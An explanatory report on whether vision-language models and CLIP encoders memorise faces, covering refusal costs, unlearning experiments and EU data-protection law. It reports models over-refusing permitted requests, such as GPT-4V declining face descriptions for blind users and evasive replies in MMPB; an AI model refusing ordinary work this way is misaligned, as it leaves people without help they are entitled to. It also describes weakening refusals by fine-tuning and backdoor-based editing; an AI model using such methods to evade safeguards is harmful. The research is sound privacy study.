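Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. Users can also train the model further, which may weaken its refusals on purpose or by accident. If the weights still link a face to a name, whoever has weakened the refusals can then get that name from the model.

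The image encoder is another weakness, because encoders such as CLIP can't refuse. Many open vision-language models contain an encoder related to CLIP, and developers often publish these encoders separately.

Users can also choose among open models, so a strict refusal policy in InternVL3 does little to protect someone whose face is also in the weights of a model that answers most personal questions. Developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can update the model behind ChatGPT for everyone at once. Whether training removed the ability or only hid it therefore matters much more for public weights.

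### What refusals cost users

Refusals can block uses that don't depend on memorized identities. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 models could recognize a person, pet or object in a new picture after the user supplied two reference pictures or a short description. A placeholder replaced the name, and a typical question was whether the person appeared in another photograph.

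When the researchers supplied reference pictures, all the closed models except Gemini gave evasive replies, mostly to questions about people. The highest count was 2,237 evasive replies to 7,501 questions, or about 30%. Before any additional conversation, closed models were better than open ones at recognizing animals (73% against 69%) and objects (79% against 76%), but worse at recognizing people (69% against 74%). Averages over a few very different models are imprecise, but refusals would produce this pattern. The count of evasive replies may be too low, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often described the picture instead of refusing outright, and the researchers didn't count those replies.

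Blind people have more to lose than most when a model refuses to describe faces. OpenAI tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and people with low vision. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what they looked like, or what people they met or came across in social media posts looked like. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, was disappointed when the app stopped telling him about people's faces.

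In response, OpenAI planned to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. This addresses part of the problem and shows a drawback of Safe-LLaVA's approach. A model that writes "a person is reading a book" protects that person's privacy but withholds the details many blind users asked for. The benchmarks on which Safe-LLaVA matched the original model left out people, so they can't measure this loss.

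OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that it hoped eventually to find a way for blind users to identify people while protecting privacy. One possibility is to let users add labelled photographs of consenting friends. An assistant could then tell a user which friend had just walked in, without having memorized anyone's face in training. But it would have to compare two photographs and say whether they show the same person, which GPT-4V's refusal training taught it not to do.

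## Unlearning experiments: can one person be removed from a model?

Refusal training changes how a model responds to questions about a face but seems to leave much of the model's knowledge in place. Unlearning aims to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually use a forget set of people to remove and a retain set of people the model should still know.

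### What retraining without the person would guarantee

Unlike a gallery, a model has no separate row for Maria Lindqvist that a developer could delete. Each photograph of her slightly changed a huge number of weights during training, and photographs of other people, dogs and bridges then changed the same weights. A developer can't simply subtract her contribution afterwards, because every later training step started from weights her photographs had already altered.

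The sure way to remove her is to delete her photographs and captions from the training data and train the model again. The new model can't reveal anything it learned from that material, because it never saw it. An unlearning method should ideally produce a model that nobody could distinguish from this retrained one. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, describe a formal version of this standard. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full data, $D_F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. For every set $T$ of possible models, the standard requires

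$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[\,U(A(D),D_F)\in T\,]}{\Pr[\,A(D\setminus D_F)\in T\,]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, unlearning is as good as retraining. If it is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10% more likely with one procedure than with the other. According to Hintersdorf and colleagues, methods with this kind of guarantee perform poorly and don't scale well. Their own method offers no such guarantee.

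Even retraining only removes the influence of data that the developer finds and deletes. If a newspaper photograph captioned with Lindqvist's married name stays in the data, the new model can learn her face from it.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing power. In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) trained small CLIP models on 400 million image-caption pairs, which took about 65 hours on 128 high-end processors. A large vision-language model needs far more computing power, and every new deletion request would require another run. One alternative is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions, so that a deletion affects only one model. The developer must then store all the parts and all the models, which is impractical at this scale.

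### Where fine-tuning stores a person

If knowledge about people were stored in a small part of the network, a developer could edit that part without changing the rest. Ko, Jang and colleagues (*Where Identity Lives*, 2026) looked for such a part in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark with profiles of 500 invented people, so it could answer questions such as "Where does this person live?" from a photograph.

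They then used a method called causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the right person's photograph and gives the right city.
2. In the corrupted run, it gets the same question with somebody else's photograph, and the right city becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the wrong photograph stays, but the researchers copy the activations of one component from the clean run. If the right city becomes likely again, that component was carrying information about who the person was.

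With $S$ for the log-probability of the right answer, the effect of a component is

$$\mathrm{IE}=S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When the researchers swapped photographs, the feed-forward parts had their strongest effects at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 of the model's 32. When they swapped typed names instead, the effects peaked in layers 0 to 5. Attention mattered most at the last token in later layers, where it seems to gather the information for the answer.

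A component can carry information without storing it, so Ko and colleagues also copied some of the fine-tuned model's weights into the original model, which had no information about the invented people. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced about 80% of the effect of copying both the feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. The feed-forward weights seem to store more of the information.

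Those weights also looked like the safest ones to change. The researchers estimated which weights mattered for questions about identity and which for questions about visible details, such as hair colour. The two sets overlapped least in the feed-forward layers and most in the image encoder and the projector.

But these experiments locate knowledge that the researchers had just added by fine-tuning. A model that learned a face from years of web pages may store the link elsewhere. Caldarella and colleagues traced such links back to the earlier training of the encoder and the language model. Ko and colleagues would expect an edit to the encoder to damage vision most. They acknowledge that the pattern they found may be sharper than the one in deployed models.

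### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\theta(a\mid I,q)$, where $a$ is the right answer to question $q$ about image $I$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the questions in the forget set, adjusting the weights to make the right answers less likely. The method has no natural stopping point, because its updates do not shrink even when an answer is a thousand times less likely than before. The model also uses the weights being changed for other people and other tasks.

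Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}=-\mathcal{L}_F+\mathcal{L}_R$$

A related method, KL minimization, keeps the model's answers about retained people close to its original answers. Both methods need a retain set. Ko and colleagues point out that a developer may no longer have one when a request arrives, and that rebuilding it would create a new privacy risk. For faces, rebuilding the set would mean assembling a file of named photographs of people who had made no request.

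Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the lack of a stopping point. It compares the model being edited with a fixed reference model, which in Ko and colleagues' version is the model before unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid I,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,q)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the strength of the push against the answer is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Both $r$ and the push start at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the push falls to about 0.12 once the answer is a thousand times less likely. Because the push weakens in this way, NPO is less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model.

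Another approach is to change only some of the weights. With $m$ for a mask that is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others, and $\eta$ for the step size, each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L})$$

A method called MMUnlearner chooses the mask by comparing gradients on the forget set with gradients on the retain set.

Ko and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They unfreeze only the quarter of the feed-forward layers with the strongest tracing effects and apply NPO to questions about the forgotten people. To protect the model's vision without a retain set, they use the forget set's own photographs. Before unlearning, they ask the model about visible details in each picture, such as the hair, clothes and background, and then train it to keep giving the same answers.

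The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after removing 25 of the 500 people.

| Method | Uses a retain set | Correct about forgotten people | Correct about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| KL minimization | yes | 72.0% | 83.7% |
| Gradient difference | yes | 54.0% | 87.9% |
| NPO | no | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| Gradient ascent | no | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Ko and colleagues' method | no | 36.0% | 74.9% |

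Restricting NPO to the selected layers lowered the score for forgotten people from 60% to 50%, and adding the questions about visible details lowered it further to 36%. When the researchers instead edited the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward layers, the model stopped working and scored 0.7% on both forgotten and retained people. A low score for forgotten people is therefore hard to interpret without the score for retained people.

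The method was weaker in other settings. With 50 people to remove, the score for those people fell only from 89% to 73%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, with 25 people to remove, it fell from 80% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Some of the remaining 36% may also be guesswork rather than knowledge. The model that graded the answers accepted any answer that shared a fact with the correct one, so naming the right country was enough when the question asked for a birthplace. A model that had never learned about these people would sometimes guess correctly. Ko and colleagues don't report a score for such a model, so the gap to real removal could be well under 36 points.

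### Removing people from an image-text encoder

An encoder such as CLIP outputs embeddings rather than written answers, so unlearning has to change those embeddings. In 2023, Hintersdorf and colleagues, who also developed the identity inference test, proposed doing this with a backdoor technique. In a backdoor attack, an attacker secretly trains a model to produce a chosen output when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues used the person to be removed as the trigger. They trained CLIP's text network to give a caption containing "Joe Biden" the embedding it would have with "human" in place of the name. They trained the image network to map photographs of the person to the average embedding of many people's faces.

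They start with a copy $\tilde M$ of the original network $M$ and minimize

$$-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}d\big(M(x),\tilde M(x)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}d\big(\Delta,\tilde M(x)\big)+\beta\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert$$

where $d$ is cosine similarity. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary inputs $T$ unchanged. The second moves inputs $Z$, which contain the person, to the neutral embedding $\Delta$, and the third stops the weights from moving far. The process takes a few minutes. It needs only the name for the text network, and about 30 photographs for the image network.

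The researchers tested the unlearning method on celebrities whom CLIP had learned from the web. After they removed up to 64 names at once, identity inference no longer detected any of those people, and accuracy on an object recognition test fell by less than one percentage point. Faces were harder to remove, because identity inference detected no one after the removal of one or two faces but began to detect some people as the number grew. Removing 64 faces also lowered accuracy by nearly five points. When the researchers edited both of CLIP's networks, identity inference again detected no one.

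Editing only the text network is closer to blocking a name than to removing a person. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that a nickname would get around the block, since "Terminator" still leads to Arnold Schwarzenegger. The image network is unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the original text network could pair the two and recover the names. A vision-language model built on the encoder would be unaffected because it uses only the image network. The edit may also reveal who asked for removal, because someone could run a list of names through the edited network and see which ones produce almost the same embedding as "human".

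*SALMUBench* offers a stricter test because it includes a model trained without the people to be forgotten. Selvas-Sala and colleagues invented 774 people and made about 60,000 captioned pictures of them, with details such as names, jobs and phone numbers. They trained one CLIP model on 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs and another on the same pairs plus the invented people. A perfect unlearning method would make the second model respond to the forgotten people's data as the first does, without changing its responses to anyone else's.

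The table shows how strongly the models match pictures of invented people to their captions. The "other people" were in the training data, but nobody asked for their removal.

| Model | Forgotten people | Other people | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the invented people | 0.322 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Trained without them | 0.142 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Perfect unlearning | 0.142 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
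| Fine-tuned on generic captions | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| CLIPErase | 0.023 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

On a more conventional test, none of the nine methods in the study removed the chosen people selectively. The researchers asked each model to find the right caption for a person's picture among 2,001 captions. VLUnlearn and CLIPErase did very well in two respects. They did as badly on forgotten people as the model that had never seen them, and they kept nearly all their general accuracy. But their scores for the other people fell just as far as their scores for the forgotten people. This was true of all nine methods, and the scores for the two groups never differed by more than 0.009.

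Selvas-Sala and colleagues think that such methods erase a general template for personal captions instead of individual facts. CLIPErase also overshot, scoring 0.023, far below the 0.142 of the model that never saw the forgotten people. It had therefore learned to push their pictures and captions apart. Someone looking for removed people could search for suspiciously poor matches.

### Four ways to reach the same person

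Vision-language models give a user more ways to ask about somebody, and unlearning can block one and leave another open. In September 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, introduced IDUnlearn-Bench to test for this. It contains 60 synthetic people, each with face pictures, fingerprints, documents and relationships to others. The researchers taught six open models about these people through direct questions, applied unlearning, and then asked 4,860 test questions, 81 per person, covering four kinds of access:

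- Attribute access goes from a name, face or fingerprint to a fact, such as an ID number.
- Identity access goes the other way, from a fact, document or picture to the person's name.
- Identity binding asks whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, for example two face pictures, or a face and a fingerprint.
- Identity reconstruction combines several clues, such as a relationship and a job.

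The table shows the results of removing five people from Qwen3-VL-4B. In this experiment, MMUnlearner edits only the language model. R2MU was designed for text-only reasoning models.

| Access to the five people | Questions | Before learning | After learning | After MMUnlearner | After R2MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 210 | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% | 12.4% |
| Identity | 110 | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 20.9% |
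| Binding | 40 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 45 | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 24.4% |

MMUnlearner more than halved attribute recall for the five people, while the model still answered 93.7% of attribute questions about the other 55. That is a reasonable success on attributes, but the model still confirmed every matching pair of observations, so a user could connect a person's records even when the model no longer gave their ID number. Reconstruction also rose slightly.

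Reconstruction rose by only two questions, from 32 to 34 out of 45, which is better evidence that it didn't fall than that it increased. The binding score has a bigger problem because every binding question shows a true match, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 100%. One of the LLaVA models did this before it had learned anything about these people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the score as a diagnostic, but without mismatched pairs it can't distinguish a model that still links the evidence from one that just tends to agree.

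Another comparison in the same study supports the same point without relying on binding. It uses facts that the model knew in both directions before unlearning. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-4B could still get from the person to the fact in 40% of cases, but in all cases it could get from the fact to the person's name, which is the direction that matters for a face recognition database.

R2MU in effect undid the whole fine-tuning. Scores for the five people it was meant to remove returned to roughly what they were before learning, so the removal looks almost perfect if only those five are tested. But recall of attributes for the 55 people who were supposed to stay also fell, from 100% to 9.1%.

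Results also varied between models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same MMUnlearner setting reduced identity access from 70.0% to 11.8% and reconstruction from 75.6% to 13.3%, while the model kept 94.5% of attributes for the other people. This was much more selective than on Qwen3-VL-4B. But LLaVA had scored 62.2% on the reconstruction questions before it learned about anyone, presumably by guessing common answers. The drop to 13.3% therefore suggests that unlearning suppressed correct answers the model could otherwise have guessed.

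Some facts are hard to unlearn because a model can guess them without remembering the person. Many people share a gender, and 41 of the 60 people take no medication. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the models could still give a forgotten person's gender by at least one route in every case, but the ID number in only 31% of cases.

### Removal or suppression?

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it, as the refusal experiments suggested. The best way to tell removal from suppression is to compare the edited model with one that never trained on the person. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, using FIUBench, a benchmark of 8,000 questions about 400 fictional people with synthetic faces. They trained LLaVA-Phi, a small vision-language model, on all 400 people, tried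 to remove 20 of them, and trained another copy on only the other 380.

One method trained the model to reply to questions about forgotten people with phrases like "I cannot answer that." Its answers then contained only 6.9% of the right keywords, compared with 13.3% for the copy that was never trained on these people and had to guess. A second test measured the probability the model assigned to the words in its answers, because text from the training data tends to contain few words with a low probability. The model trained to refuse scored 64.2, and the copy scored 12.3. The model still held the information, and its keyword score was low because it refused instead of guessing.

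Gradient ascent came close to the copy on both tests, scoring 14.0% and 13.0. But its answers about the people it should have kept scored only 10.0 out of 100 for quality, compared with 83.3 for the copy.

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of comparison for 11 methods, using 200 invented authors and 3,770 pictures. Its "gold" model, trained only on the authors to be kept, scored 0.19 on the forgotten authors and 0.51 on the retained ones. The model trained on everyone scored 0.35 and 0.51. Four methods reduced both scores to zero. Two came fairly close to the gold model, one scoring 0.22 and 0.48 and the other 0.25 and 0.51. Both train the model partly towards "I don't know" answers, so given the FIUBench results, they may well have suppressed the information. On the benchmark's measure of forgetting quality, where the gold model gets 1.00, no method beat the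 0.85 that the model scored before unlearning.

### Relearning tests

Another way to detect hidden knowledge is to train the edited model a little more and see what comes back. Ko and colleagues designed this test well by retraining each model on some of the forgotten people and then asking about the others. Training a model on the fact that one invented person lives in Munich gives it no information about where another lives. Apart from a few lucky guesses, if the model can then name the second person's city, that information must still have been in its weights.

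After retraining on 30% of the forgotten people, the gradient ascent model regained 30.4 percentage points on the rest. It had lost 44 points in unlearning, so more than two thirds of the apparent forgetting was reversible. The KL minimization model regained 7.8 of the 12 points it had lost, a similar share. The model unlearned with Ko and colleagues' own method regained only 2.9 of 48 points.

This result is the best evidence in these experiments that an edit can do more than suppress information. But it comes from one run with 25 invented people, and an attacker could train for longer or choose better questions. The researchers say the test doesn't certify removal.

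Relearning matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain those.

### People the model learned from the web

In MLLMU-Bench, FIUBench, CLEAR and IDUnlearn-Bench, researchers teach a model about invented people and then remove that knowledge. Using invented people means they know exactly what the model learned, can train a copy without it, and expose nobody's private life. Ma and colleagues chose invented people partly because real private individuals are rare in training data and nobody knows which of them a model has learned.

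The drawback of using invented people is that the model learned about them recently, from a small set of similar questions that the developer can list in full. A model learns a real person's face from captions scattered throughout its training, among unrelated material. Ma and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't account for knowledge from pretraining. Success on invented people is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on Lindqvist.

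A few studies have tried to remove real people from a model. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) chose 500 of the most famous people in history and collected facts about them from Wikipedia. They kept only questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could already answer well, so they didn't have to teach it the facts first. They then used gradient difference, an unlearning method, to remove 150 of the people, and tested the model on questions with fixed answer options.

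| Questions about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, shown in a photograph | 60.4% | 14.0% |
| Forgotten people, named in text | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Retained people, shown in a photograph | 62.1% | 62.7% |

After unlearning, the model could no longer connect the person's face to the facts about them, but it still had those facts. Guang and colleagues count this as a failure, because anyone who types the person's name can still get the personal information. It is closer to a success if the aim is to stop the model from acting as a face recognition database, since such a database is used to identify people from their faces. The model handled everyone else's photographs as well as before, and its score on a general test of visual ability fell only from 90.1% to 86.2%.

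The 14.0% score is suspiciously low, though. If each question had four options, a model that was only guessing would score about 25% or more. The lower score suggests that the model still reacts to these faces and avoids the right answer.

A database can also delete a single field and keep the rest of the row. Guang and colleagues tested whether a model can do the same, using language models to choose which facts each public figure would probably want removed. With photographs, gradient difference lowered accuracy on the chosen facts only from 62.5% to 58.9%. NPO lowered it to 40.8%, but also lowered accuracy on the facts that should have stayed, from 61.2% to 47.7%.

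Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, studied whether a model can unlearn the names of people it recognizes by face. They picked ten celebrities from VGGFace2 whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognized in more than 400 photographs each, and tested 13 methods for removing three of them from the model. They then tried to recover the names by adding hints to the prompt and by retraining the model, either on more photographs of the same kind or on different but related data. They conclude that many methods often hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

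In one test, the unlearned model is retrained on photographs of the forgotten celebrities, with answers from the original model that include their names. This would teach the names even to a model that had never learned them. Recovering the names this way is evidence that the model had retained them only if it happens faster than a model could learn a new face. A name that returns after a hint, or after training on unrelated people, is much stronger evidence.

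### What a model should do with a face it has forgotten

Qwen3-VL-4B tends to give a wrong name when it doesn't recognize a face, according to *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), so successfully unlearning Lindqvist's name could lead it to name an innocent stranger instead. The researchers therefore trained the model to write that it could not identify the person. This adds suppression to removal and makes the two harder to tell apart from the model's output.

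*Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a more useful reply, in which the model treats a forgotten celebrity like a stranger, describing what is visible and leaving out personal facts. LLaVA-1.6 describes a stranger's apparent age and hair, but when it recognizes Angelina Jolie, it gives her name and lists her films. The proposed reply would also suit the blind users who lost descriptions of faces when GPT-4V began to refuse.

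### Many requests, one after another

If people have a right to erasure, requests will keep arriving as long as a model is in use. But most of the experiments remove everyone in a single batch, and larger batches tend to be harder. Faces in CLIP became harder to remove as their number grew, and Ko and colleagues' method produced less forgetting with 50 people than with 25.

Sun and colleagues also found that identity access usually remained higher after removing five people than after removing one. On Qwen3-VL-4B, identity access after MMUnlearner was 9.1% with one person removed and 49.1% with five. But this comparison isn't fair, because the one-person run did far more general damage, leaving only 68.6% of attributes for retained people, compared with 93.7% in the five-person run. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the damage was about equal, identity access rose from 4.5% to 11.8%.

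Ko and colleagues came closest to testing successive removal requests, with a two-step experiment on LLaVA-1.5. They first tried to remove facts the model could give from a typed name, then facts it could give from a photograph. When they edited the whole language model both times, the second step only lowered correct answers from photographs of forgotten people from 72% to 64%. Over the two steps, correct text answers about retained people halved, from 36% to 18%. Editing only the layers that tracing had identified for each step worked better. Correct answers from photographs of forgotten people fell to 38%, and correct text answers about retained people stayed at 34%.

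Two removal steps are weak evidence of what would happen after two hundred. In the main experiment, removing 25 people lowered correct answers about the others from 83.4% to 74.9%, a loss of about a tenth. If each further batch of 25 lowered accuracy by the same proportion, five batches in total would leave it at about 49%. The losses might not compound this way, but a developer would have to find out before promising to honour every removal request.

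Unlearning a face also requires photographs of it. A private individual who wanted to be removed from CLIP with the backdoor method would have to send the developer about 30. Because the next model will train on much of the same web data and may learn the face again, the developer would probably need to keep the photographs, which over time would form a gallery of people who had asked not to be recognized.

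## How data protection law and the EU AI Act classify such a model

Two EU laws matter most for a model that can name faces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including some ways of building face recognition databases. A model could contain personal data under the GDPR without being a face recognition database under the AI Act.

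### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a provider has a lot to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data protection authorities, explained how to judge such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB asks the authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and rejects the idea that such models always are.

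A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, current technology and any other information that person may have.

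The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so an average over many people isn't enough. If $p_i$ is the larger of the two likelihoods for person $i$, the test amounts to

$$\max_i\,p_i\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever counts as insignificant. The EDPB gives no number for it.

The EDPB is stricter about models designed to provide personal data from their training, and says such models cannot be anonymous. One of its examples is a model designed to reply with such data when a user asks about a specific person. This example might cover an assistant built to answer questions about public figures. It fits CLIP less well, because CLIP learned names as a by-product of matching pictures to captions.

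### What measured extraction rates would show

The best encoder in Webster and Furon's audit identified about a third of 8,000 public figures with few mistakes, so the likelihood of extraction for those people is clearly not insignificant. Even an encoder that identified only 0.65% of the 8,000 could identify about 50 people, and the test applies to each person.

The means of identification also look reasonable, at least for public figures. The encoders are public, anyone can download a list of a million names, and photographs of celebrities are easy to find. Some assistants will name a celebrity in a photograph if a user asks. The case is weaker for private individuals, because nobody has shown that a released model can name them reliably.

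The link between a face and a name is information about a person, even if the tester already has the face and, with an encoder, types the names too, because the tester doesn't know which name belongs to the face. Identity inference is also a kind of membership test, which the EDPB lists among the attacks that providers could test their models against.

The EDPB points out that data extracted from a model can be personal even when it is inaccurate, so low precision in naming people is not a complete defence. But if a model gives a stranger a name that merely suits their age and sex, the name reveals nothing the model learned about that stranger.

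Proving that a model is anonymous is much harder than proving that it isn't. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 randomly chosen people from its training data and recovers none of their names. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the training data named 10 million people, the model could name up to 30,000 of them. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

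The EDPB asks authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and accepts that they may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. Refusal training therefore helps a provider's case much less if the weights are public.

A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful, but the provider needs a legal basis for the personal data in it, such as a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. If the original training was unlawful, a second company that deploys the model is expected to have checked how it was developed. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect its later use.

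### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information in Germany took a very different position. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models do not store personal data, even if their training data contained it.

The Hamburg Commissioner's argument starts with how a model processes text. The model splits the invented name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is information about her. Its weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another across the whole training text. The EU's Court of Justice has treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data, but these point to a particular person or their property. The Commissioner finds no such targeted association in a model.

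The paper also responds to objections based on extraction attacks. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and checking whether the statement came from the training data requires access to that data. Attacks also take expertise and money, and German law may prohibit some of them. This matters because the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort.

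These arguments are about text and are weaker for faces. If an encoder scores new photographs of a woman higher with her name than with a million other names, it associates her face with a particular person, even though no single weight contains that association. The match is unlikely to be luck if her name scores highest across many photographs. A tester can check the name against public sources without seeing the training data, and may be able to get the model to name a celebrity without attacking it.

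Other German authorities have also departed from Hamburg's view. In July 2025, the federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. The EDPB's view that information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters contradicts the claim that abstraction into weights removes personal data. National authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, so Hamburg's position now has less authority. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

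In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* explains that under the proposal, data would fall outside the GDPR for a company that could not reasonably identify anyone from it. A company hosting a model might have used this to argue that the weights were not personal data in its hands. But the EU's member states rejected the change in their negotiating position of October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

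### An analogy from copyright

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them almost unchanged. The same month, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" under British law, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

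The difference is partly about evidence, so the Munich ruling on lyrics is a useful comparison for faces. The judges treated the fact that the lyrics could be reliably recovered from the model as proof that it contained them, although no one could point to where in the model they were stored.

But copyright protects the expression in a particular work, and a model can name a woman without being able to reproduce any photograph of her. So a ruling that a model's weights contain no copies would not show that they contain no personal data. Nor would a ruling that they do contain copies settle the question, since a model could memorize a song that reveals nothing about an identifiable person. Both judgments also come from lower courts, and the London one applies British law.

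### When a face becomes biometric data

The GDPR gives extra protection to some biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm their unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a face doesn't meet this definition by itself. The Council of Europe (2021) made the same distinction in its face recognition guidelines, which interpret a separate data protection treaty.

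An embedding in a conventional face recognition gallery clearly qualifies as biometric data, because a network computed it from a face to identify the person. A CLIP embedding is harder to classify. It also results from technical processing and sometimes allows identification, but it describes the whole picture and probably can't be used to name most people in the training data.

The purpose of the processing also matters, because Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A developer can argue that it trained a model to describe pictures, not to identify people, but that argument is much weaker when a user uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for a name. If the user asks only about the colour of the stranger's tie, nobody is trying to identify the stranger,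 even though the model's middle layers may still encode the stranger's name.

Famous people still have this protection. One exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but the EDPB cites a ruling that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public. A politician who posts a portrait might meet that standard, but one photographed leaving a restaurant probably would not. The EDPB chose not to analyse special categories of data, which include biometric data, so its opinion leaves this area open.

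The Digital Omnibus could change this part of the law too. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data, including biometric data, that ends up in AI training sets. White reports that the member states' version would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. Their text would also let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this would make such processing automatically lawful, with no real safeguards beyond the rights people already have. None of these GDPR changes had become law by late October 2026.

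### What erasure could require

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data on several grounds, including that the company processed it unlawfully or that they successfully objected to processing the company had justified by legitimate interest. The company must normally respond within a month. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, so a head of government would probably find it harder to have their name removed than a private individual.

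What the provider must erase depends on whether the weights contain personal data. On Hamburg's view, Maria Lindqvist could demand that the provider delete her data from the model's inputs and outputs, but not from the model itself. A filter that blocked her name might be enough. If the weights contain her data, as the EDPB's reasoning allows, some of it would remain there even after the provider deleted the original photographs and filtered the answers.

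Since retraining is expensive and unlearning is unreliable, a provider could argue that it has erased Lindqvist's data once the likelihood of recovering them is insignificant. An authority could then apply the EDPB's anonymity test to her alone, by trying to recover her name before and after the edit. For a public model, the authority should also try to recover her name after retraining the model on other people, since outsiders could do the same. The EDPB has not endorsed this procedure, but it follows fairly naturally from its test.

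Partial removal could sometimes be enough. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that Google could be required to remove certain results from a search for a man's name, even if the web pages stayed online. By analogy, an authority might accept an edit that stopped a model from naming Lindqvist from her face, even if the model could still answer questions about her when a user typed her name. The analogy isn't perfect, because the search engine had separate entries that Google could remove.

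Erasure is harder once a model's weights are published, because other companies may have copies. The GDPR requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell other companies using the data about an erasure request. Those companies would then need a way to apply the edit to their own versions, which they may have trained further.

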